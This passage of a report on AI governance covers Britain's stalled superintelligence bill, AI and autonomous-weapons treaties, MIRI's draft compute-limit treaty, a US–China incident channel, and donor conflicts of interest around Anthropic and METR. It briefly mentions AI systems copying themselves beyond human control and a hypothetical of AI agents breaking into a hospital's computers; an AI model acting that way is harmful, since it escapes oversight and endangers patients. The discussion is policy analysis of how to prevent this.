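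Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. The signatories make up about 5 percent of Parliament. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get far after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. The government also rejected a "kill switch" for AI models in emergencies.

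ControlAI has an unusually strong claim to have originated a bill, since it wrote the text. It also helped bring a proposed ban on superintelligence before Parliament, though few British politicians had discussed the idea a few years earlier. But the bill has created no legal duty.

### Why Europe has a law and Britain does not

The EU had a large advantage because it was already drafting a law. When ChatGPT came out, legislators had been working on the AI Act for a year and a half, so advocates only had to persuade them to add rules to a bill that was likely to pass anyway. The European elections of June 2024 also gave negotiators a deadline. In Britain, advocates needed the government to start a new bill, find time for it in Parliament and decide what it should cover. Breese (2026) reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was still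 struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

A British government with a majority decides how the House of Commons spends most of its time, so a campaign can win over many backbenchers and still fail if ministers disagree. In the EU, the European Parliament could defend the rules against the governments of three of the largest member states because the Act could not pass without its approval. The kind of support ControlAI won among backbenchers would probably have had more effect there than in London.

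British ministers also had other priorities. Sunak wanted to attract AI companies, and Labour put economic growth first. When Parliament debated an AI-related law, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, the dispute was mainly about copyright. That dispute made it harder for the government to confront technology companies again, especially over dangers that most voters had not yet experienced.

American pressure alone is a weaker explanation. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed their AI bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration, but American officials pressed the EU too. In August 2023, under President Biden, they sent European negotiators suggested edits to the AI Act, including one that would have let experts checking foundation models be only "sufficiently" independent. In 2025, under Trump, they objected to the Code. The EU kept its rules, perhaps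 because it had adopted the Act before Trump returned to office, and repealing a law requires the same institutions to agree again. Britain, by contrast, could give way by not introducing a bill.

Britain's reasons for waiting have become less convincing since the summer of 2026. Burnham warned in November that AI was at a "tipping point", and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI bill. Burnham's main response so far is to seek an agreement among G20 countries in November 2027, when Britain will lead the group.

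## Treaties and other international rules

The G20 agreement that Burnham wants in 2027 would probably be a political statement, like the 2023 Bletchley declaration, because the G20 cannot make law. Governments need a treaty to bind one another legally. The Council of Europe opened the first treaty specifically about AI for signature in 2024, but it was still not in force in late October 2026. Donor-funded groups have asked for much stricter treaties, so far without success.

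### How a treaty becomes binding

A treaty usually goes through five steps:

1. **Negotiation.** Governments agree on a text, either by vote or by consensus. Under consensus, one determined country can block it.
2. **Signature.** A government declares its support for the text.
3. **Ratification.** The state formally accepts the obligations, usually after its parliament has approved them.
4. **Entry into force.** The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it.
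5. **Domestic law.** States pass any laws they need to carry out the treaty.

Signing a treaty has a small legal effect even before ratification. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids signatories to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. A country that had signed but not ratified a treaty on reporting AI incidents would not have to set up a reporting system, but it could not work to make the system impossible.

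### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must assess the risks of AI systems, set up independent oversight, and give people harmed by these systems a way to complain (Council of Europe, 2024). They must also consider whether to ban some uses of AI, but they don't have to ban any.

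The exemptions cover much of what worries AI safety donors:

- **National defence** is outside the convention altogether.
- **National security:** states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their security interests, though those activities must still respect international law.
- **Research and development:** systems not yet available for use are exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
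- **Private companies:** each state must address the risks they create, but can choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures".

The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* traces the treaty's focus on risk to the EU. It describes the text as a combination of EU and American priorities, including the choice each party has over how to cover private companies. The EU and Norway have said they will apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU plans to do so mainly through its AI Act, so the treaty is unlikely to add much to what developers in Europe already have to do.

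By late October 2026, 21 parties had signed the convention, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to dnoticias.pt's *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial*. The EU completed ratification on 15 May.

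The convention needs four more ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member of the Council, and none of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Those three ratifications will therefore probably come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain. Once the last necessary country ratifies, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If that country ratified on 10 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

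Governments have little reason to ratify the convention quickly. Portfolio discusses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term for it, "expressive hard law", which means that it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal. A government can take credit for signing without changing its laws. Ratifying takes parliamentary time, and once the convention is in force, a conference of its members will monitor how they implement it. The conference can make recommendations but cannot impose fines, and a state can leave with about three months' notice.

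It is hard to credit AI safety donors with any of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The organization reports that 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part in the drafting, but does not say who funded them. The work began in 2019, before most of the safety groups now active in policy existed. The text has no compute threshold and does not require tests for dangerous capabilities. Digital rights groups campaigned against the exemptions for companies and national security, but largely failed.

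### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Donor-funded AI groups have been much more visible in the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines these as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without a human approving the strike. A remotely piloted drone does not count if its operator chooses every target. The rules that protect civilians in war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically covers these weapons.

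Human rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded a year later, brought AI researchers and publicity to the cause. In 2015 it published an open letter from thousands of researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2017 it worked with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell on *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that assassinate people. Jaan Tallinn, an FLI co-founder and donor, gave a keynote at an Austrian government conference on autonomous weapons in 2024.

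Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026. The members responded by mandating experts to discuss an instrument for ten days a year, without deciding whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that this tied them to a low level of ambition for three years.

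Russia has also used procedure to slow the talks. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Russia would confirm the rules for that year's annual meeting only if the other states restricted observers, including campaigners. The members met informally instead.

Campaigners have done better in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2023 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia and India voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. The resolution mainly requested a report on states' views. In October 2026 the committee approved a more demanding resolution, which called for states to negotiate an instrument, and the Red Cross counted 163 states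 in support. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so a government can vote for one without taking on any legal obligation.

### The 2026 talks

The experts agreed in September 2026 on a report that included possible elements of an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross had argued in August that the draft was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. The members' five-yearly review conference in November could have started those negotiations.

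In a compromise reached on 21 November, members agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

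The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Supporters of a treaty gained a stronger mandate, under which experts are to develop an instrument instead of only discussing its elements, as before. But they missed Guterres's deadline, and any of the 128 members could block a treaty again in 2028. Brazil's ambassador described the problem as "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority", according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

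The majority of countries could negotiate elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots has praised talks under the UN General Assembly because nobody can stall them by abusing the consensus rule. But the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons could stay away from those talks.

### Treaties made without the major powers

Campaigners against landmines faced the same choice in 1996, when a review conference of the same weapons convention tightened the rules on mines but refused to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa a year later and sign a ban. Negotiators met outside the UN, and 122 countries signed in December 1997. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six non-profits had started in 1992, shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. The campaign's supporters included George Soros's foundation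 and several governments.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) copied this approach. It started in Australia in 2007 with help from a local foundation and later received large sums from the Norwegian government. FLI collected thousands of scientists' signatures in support of the 2017 negotiations. The UN conference adopted the ban that July by 122 votes to 1.

| | Landmine ban | Nuclear ban | Autonomous weapons |
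|---|---|---|---|
| **Campaign begins** | 1992 | 2007 | 2013 |
| **Where states negotiated** | Separate process led by Canada | UN conference | Weapons convention |
| **Could one state block it?** | No | No | Yes |
| **Text adopted** | 1997 | 2017 | None |
| **In force** | 1999, after 40 ratifications | 2021, after 50 ratifications | No |
| **Absent powers** | United States, Russia, China, India | All nine nuclear-armed states | Not yet known |

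Both bans are binding law, so advocates can win treaties that the strongest military powers reject. The landmine ban also changed what many armies did. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States, which never joined, mostly avoided using landmines for decades. The nuclear ban has had much less practical effect. None of its members had nuclear weapons when they joined, and the nuclear-armed states have continued to modernise theirs.

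Countries may leave even the landmine ban when they face a serious threat. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack. In March 2026, ThePrint described those withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the talks on autonomous weapons.

A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers might work partly like the landmine ban, since dozens of armies can buy or build armed drones and many of their governments might accept limits. Frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons because a few countries have almost all of it. Without the United States and China, a treaty on training the most capable models would miss nearly all the leading developers, even if every other state ratified it.

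### Carnegie and the Nunn–Lugar programme

Philanthropy can also help produce international results through an ordinary domestic law. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of nuclear weapons spread across several of its republics. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had funded research on preventing nuclear war since the 1980s. In November 1991 a Harvard team it funded, led by Ashton Carter, published *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, which examined what could happen to the weapons and how American help could keep them secure.

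Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, had already tried to get Congress to pay for such help, but his colleagues resisted foreign aid during a recession. Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter together with Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. The two senators then invited colleagues to hear Carter's findings. Within days the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a new version of the proposal, which let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million from its existing budget. President George H. W. Bush signed it in December.

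The programme helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons on their territory, and eventually paid to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. It is one of the best cases for philanthropy influencing law, because the research came before the vote, the foundation's president arranged the decisive meeting, and the statute produced results that inspectors could count. However, Carnegie was not solely responsible. Nunn chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and had worried about the weapons since visiting Moscow after the failed coup that August, so Congress might have acted later even without the Harvard study.

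AI safety donors have copied parts of this method by paying for experts who can brief legislators at short notice. But Nunn and Lugar offered money to governments that wanted it, and no large American industry stood to lose. A law limiting AI training would require American companies to give up something valuable, and their foreign competitors would gain unless other countries passed similar laws.

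### Red lines and a draft treaty

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviours and uses, and to enforce the bans. Their examples included letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance and building systems that can copy themselves without human control. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley organised the call. The Future Society and the Berkeley centre have both received money from AI safety donors.

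The call let governments choose the limits and the form of the agreement. This helped it attract signatures from people with different worries, but it left the hardest part of the work to be done. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026, and Britain's target date for a G20 agreement is almost a year after the call's deadline.

Major powers can disagree even about a narrow limit on AI. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. Yet in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping had jointly affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments may accept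 a principle in their own statements but still reject a text written by others.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the donor-funded charity led by Nate Soares, went into far more detail. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before scientists know how to control it. Its main provisions are:

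- a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, with monitoring of smaller ones from 10^22
- a requirement to keep any group of more than 16 top-end chips (Nvidia H100s or their equivalent) in a registered, monitored facility
- limits on research that would make dangerous models cheaper to train or help people to evade monitoring

MIRI's draft would forbid training above a limit set at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Developers above the EU or American threshold may still train their models, but they have to test them or publish reports.

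The chip limit is meant to stop anyone from breaking the training limit in secret. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. Sixteen of them would do about 6.4 × 10^15 a second and need almost five years to reach 10^24 operations. Someone could still connect many small groups of chips over the internet, which is one reason the draft also includes tracking of chips from the factory.

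No government has adopted MIRI's text. For now, its value is in showing governments how much inspection a ban on superintelligence might require and how much research might be lost.

### Scientific dialogues and the US–China channel

Donors have also paid for unofficial contact with China. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Their funders include the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which is not part of the effective altruism network. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

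In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines on AI systems that copy themselves or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked governments for agreements on reporting incidents and preparing for emergencies.

Two years later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to something similar but much more limited. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

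The announcement created no binding law. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what information each side would share. The governments were still developing it on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release.

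In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, the US government could warn China only if the company had reported the break-in. No federal law yet requires such reports, so passing the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill could help the channel more than another summit would.

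The scientists proposed incident reporting well before the governments took it up, so their dialogues could have influenced that decision, but it is much less clear that they did. Washington and Moscow have had a nuclear hotline since 1963, and the Hugging Face attack gave officials an obvious reason to want one for AI. The dialogues may have helped most by giving Chinese and American experts a shared vocabulary before their governments were ready to talk. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

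### The prospects for a binding AI treaty

Supporters of an AI treaty can point out that governments once dismissed the landmine ban as unrealistic too. Campaigners won it in only five years, partly because sympathetic governments took over the negotiations and the text was simple. Great powers also sometimes change their minds about their interests. If American and Chinese leaders both came to fear losing control of their own models, each would have a selfish reason to limit the other's training and accept limits in return. In that case, a detailed text like MIRI's could save negotiators months.

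Each side would still need to know that the other was obeying. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after ratifying it. AI training is in some ways easier to find than a biological weapons programme, because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and a few companies make most of the advanced chips. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, so inspectors would have to learn what the chips were doing without seeing military or commercial secrets.

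Better training methods would also weaken any fixed compute limit. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, which is below MIRI's limit. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips, and many people would object to it even if it worked.

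Great-power interests are currently a bigger obstacle than verification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's report that the September results might be close to the most the US-China relationship can now support. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so Beijing would see a freeze as a way to make the American lead permanent.

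A US president also needs two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all of them vote. From January 2027, reaching 67 will require at least 11 Republican votes, the same number as overriding a veto. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. In 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people, modelled partly on American law, got 61 votes but failed.

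A president can avoid the Senate vote on a treaty by making an executive agreement, but the next president may be able to drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order on AI. Congress could instead pass a statute that limits American developers once China adopts equivalent rules, which would take 60 votes in the Senate rather than 67. A statute can produce results abroad, as Nunn and Lugar's did, though theirs was much easier to pass.

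Other countries may also ask who is paying for the campaign. Coefficient, Longview, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are American or British, and together they gave more than 90 percent of the 2025 total from the five independent funders compared earlier. The fifth, Macroscopic Ventures, is Swiss. Some of these funders' grantees work in other countries, but officials in Brazil or Nigeria could still reasonably wonder whether rich people in the countries that lead in AI should decide which dangers a treaty covers, especially if it limited technology that Brazilian or Nigerian companies had not yet developed.

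The landmine campaign also took money from rich countries, but it had national campaigns and survivors' groups in places where mines were killing people, such as Cambodia. Stop Killer Robots, with more than 300 member organisations, has a similar base. Groups that want a treaty on superintelligence have a much smaller one, partly because the harm they fear has not happened. Donors could pay local groups in Africa, Asia and Latin America to do more research and campaigning, provided those groups were free to reach different conclusions. China would remain largely closed to foreign donors, because a law in force since 2017 tightly restricts how foreign non-profits can fund Chinese organisations.

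## Conflicts of interest and the charge of undue influence

American critics accuse AI safety donors of holding shares in a company while funding the groups that inspect it, backing rules that shield large laboratories from competition, and setting public priorities without being elected. These accusations often appear together, but each needs different evidence. A donor with no AI shares could still have too much influence over policy, and someone with no money at stake could sincerely support a rule that happens to help large companies.

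### Donors who own shares in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which the company announced in May 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The people or organisations behind four of the five independent funders compared earlier therefore invested in Anthropic early. Longview is the exception, though it mostly directs other people's money.

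Their current holdings are harder to establish. A prospectus has to list the holdings of directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5 percent of a class of shares, so smaller stakes can go undisclosed. The best estimate for Moskovitz and Tuna comes from Forbes, as reported in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The couple moved their Anthropic stake into an unnamed non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and Forbes later put it at no more than 0.8 percent of the company.

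| Holder | Stake in Anthropic | Value at the $1.5 trillion listing |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit vehicle | Up to 0.8% (Forbes estimate) | Up to $12 billion |
| Jaan Tallinn | Not public | Unknown |
| Seven co-founders | About 240 million shares each | About $140 billion to $165 billion together, with 80% pledged to philanthropy |
| Donor-advised funds whose shares Dario Amodei votes | 4.6 million shares | Roughly $400 million to $450 million |
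| Amazon and Google | Over 5% each | Over $75 billion each |

The figures for the co-founders' and donor-advised funds' holdings come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which summarises the prospectus, and those for Amazon and Google come from Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. KSL's figure for the co-founders' pledge implies that their shares are worth about $140 billion in total, but Mint, writing before the listing, valued the largest single holding at nearly $24 billion, which implies about $165 billion for all seven co-founders. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donor takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. Amodei, the chief executive, can vote these funds' shares under irrevocable proxies, even though the shares belong to a charity. The proxies add little to his power, because a company the founders control was to hold 50.1 percent of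 the votes anyway.

Moskovitz tells critics that "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." This is a good reply to the claim that he funds safety work to enrich himself. But a foundation has financial interests too, since it can give away more when its shares rise. Suppose a foundation holds $12 billion of Anthropic shares and gives $10 million to a group that tests the company's models. If a damaging test result lowered the share price by 1 percent, the foundation would lose $120 million, twelve times its grant. Readers of the test results ought to know about an interest of that size, even though it doesn't prove that anyone acts on it.

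Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once lived with her brother Dario, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. When Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Dario, then at OpenAI, lived with Karnofsky and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela. Karnofsky has since left the funder and now works at Anthropic, where he has stock units and options.

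### Kevin Bass's allegations about METR

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with almost the same access as employees. Within days the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged on X that METR, the most likely evaluator, could not judge Anthropic independently. He argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. He also said that the same money funds the Tarbell Center's journalism, and that its alarming stories about AI push up Anthropic's value. Bass called for a congressional investigation, and his post drew nearly five million views. Protos reported his claims without checking whether they were true.

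The connection between Moskovitz and METR is the weakest part of the argument. METR's website lists supporters including Longview, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, but not Coefficient, though the list is incomplete and gives no amounts. METR's first large grant, about $17 million, came through a donor collaboration run by the conference organiser TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Some of Moskovitz's money may have reached METR indirectly, since Open Philanthropy has given millions to Longview. Bass overlooked a better-documented link. METR also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round.

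Alexander Berger of Coefficient replied that the Anthropic shares did not go to his organisation. They may not be in Good Ventures either. Its latest tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but groups private investments into broad categories without naming Anthropic. In November 2025, Forbes valued the couple's Anthropic stake at $500 million, about 5 percent of Good Ventures' assets. If the stake is now worth about $12 billion, it exceeds the total assets reported in that filing. Bass's theory therefore explains very little about grants made before 2026, but the conflict he describes could become serious for later ones.

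Some published figures are unreliable. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *稱找第三方評鑑機構衡量模型風險 X用戶：Anthropic自導自演AI末日論* that the stake had grown to $770 million. This looks like a misplaced decimal point, because 0.8 percent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May was about $7.7 billion. Protos reported "annualized" commitments to METR of $142 million by doubling the $71 million that METR had announced over six months, although donors often make commitments in bursts and spread them over several years.

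METR says it has never taken money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, by METR's founder, Beth Barnes, describes an earlier, looser rule under which METR could accept gifts from some laboratory employees, but not from senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove.

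AI companies give METR free use of their models, which it needs for its research. No donor can provide access to an unreleased model, so METR may depend more on the companies' goodwill than on any one funder.

Bass's theory also depends on alarming stories raising Anthropic's value, but they could easily lower it. In June the government forced one of the company's models off the market because of its dangers, and Amodei's warnings made the company a political target just before it sold shares to the public.

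If donors had corrupted METR's work, one would expect METR to be lenient with Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Either an honest or a timid evaluator could have reached that conclusion. Protos's account of Bass's post contains no example of a donor changing a METR finding.

Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside METR, has a much more direct link to Coefficient, including a $36 million grant. A harsh report on OpenAI could in theory help a funder with Anthropic shares. But Stan reported that OpenAI chose both investigators.

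A shortage of staff may also be a bigger problem than money. Anthropic gave a team of six METR researchers employee-level access for eight weeks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but thought six people could not audit a frontier laboratory. He expected them to spend most of their time reading the company's documents and inevitably miss things.

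### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a private interest instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In his view, the company was encouraging state laws that would hurt start-ups.

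The economic argument is sound but incomplete. If a safety law costs every AI company $5 million a year in staff, testing and legal fees, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 10 percent. The large company might welcome the law as a cheap way to get rid of a competitor.

Legislators have mostly removed this advantage by exempting small companies. Amodei replied to Sacks that California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The law could still discourage a company from growing past the threshold, but $5 million would be only 1 percent of a company's revenue at that point.

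People who study AI policy tend to fear the opposite kind of capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it, or get it to emphasise some goals at the expense of others. The researchers counted how many interviews mentioned each route to influence:

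| How companies influence policy | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The study recorded what experts believed and did not measure how often companies succeeded. Seventeen people are also too few to treat small differences between the rows as meaningful. Donors use several of the same methods, including research grants, journalism fellowships and agenda-setting, so the list is useful for examining their influence as well as that of companies.

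Most large laboratories fought the stricter safety rules, which they should have wanted if the rules mainly served their interests. OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, Google asked European negotiators to drop their top tier of rules, and OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future. OpenAI and Anthropic did support the Illinois audit law, which largely tests companies against their own published commitments. This record suggests that companies are more likely to weaken safety rules than to propose them.

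The best recent example is Anthropic's draft of a federal law, which leaked in autumn 2026 after the company had shared it with a few congressional offices. According to the blogger thezvi, the draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended it in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that the federal standard should replace state rules only in narrow areas such as testing disclosures and incident reports, and promised to rewrite the draft to protect state rules on evaluators and shutdown. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have asked a court to block a model, but only with a supporting assessment from an independent evaluator. That would have given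 evaluators such as METR much more power and made their funding matter more.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the draft's public critics, listed other decisions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's reputation for caution, including its retreat from a promise to slow down if it could not show that its models were safe. Amodei answered by listing costly decisions that supported that reputation, such as backing SB 53 and refusing to sell to Chinese companies, and argued that critics could find a hidden motive for any of them.

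Encode has received money through the fund of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Encode would be an odd group to support if Anthropic's early investors were using their grants to protect the company.

### What gives donors the right to choose

Even a donor with no shares and no interest in helping big companies has power that most citizens lack. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political philosopher Rob Reich argues that a large foundation deserves scrutiny as well as gratitude, because voters cannot remove its trustees, it has no customers who could leave, it can last forever, and taxpayers help pay for it.

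If an American donor deducts a $1 million gift from income taxed at 35 percent, the government collects $350,000 less. The public in effect pays about a third of the gift, while the donor decides what it is for. This objection does not apply to gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, which donors cannot deduct.

Reich thinks foundations can serve democracy and does not want to abolish them. In his view, they can fund long experiments that companies avoid because they may never make a profit and politicians avoid because results come after the next election. Officials can then adopt what works. This is a good defence of the donors who funded research on AI risk in 2015, when governments were ignoring it. The argument is weaker for donors spending millions to get a particular bill through Congress in 2026, when legislators already know about the subject and the donors are trying to settle a current political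 dispute.

Critics such as Deborah Raji think this money crowds out work on bias, privacy and other present harms. Experiments found no such distraction among the public, but the EU's Code of Practice gives the argument some support, because discrimination became an optional risk to assess while loss of control stayed compulsory.

The American record supports the critics less. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) points out that the White House's March 2026 framework for a national AI law left out bias, transparency, environmental damage and adults' privacy. Sacks, one of the framework's main architects, regards rules against algorithmic discrimination as "ideological meddling". Safety donors are very unlikely to have persuaded him to ignore present harms, since he was attacking those donors at the time.

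Defenders of the donors argue that without this funding, companies would face little organised opposition. Companies have much larger lobbying budgets, which supports this argument. But a debate between technology companies and people who became rich from technology companies is still narrow. Donors can widen it by funding groups that have their own members or that disagree with the donors.

Some executives make the democratic objection for their own purposes. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the military software company Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, arguing that a small enlightened group wants to restrict everyone else. He may still be right about donors, but the same objection applies to his own influence, since he is also unelected and his company sells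 AI to governments.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become more like an ordinary business, the company's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven non-profits to find out whether he was funding or directing its critics. The non-profits included Encode, FLI, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

Calvin made Encode's subpoena public that October. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought it to his home one evening in August, and that OpenAI had demanded all his communications about SB 53, which was then before the legislature. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, so it was fair to ask about its funding. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

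Kwon's argument justifies asking about Musk's money, and FLI had in fact received millions from him in its early years. But the argument does not justify demanding everything an advocate wrote about a bill that OpenAI had an interest in weakening. Such demands can do damage even if a court never enforces them. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover the group because of its dispute with OpenAI.

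### The Trump administration and effective altruism

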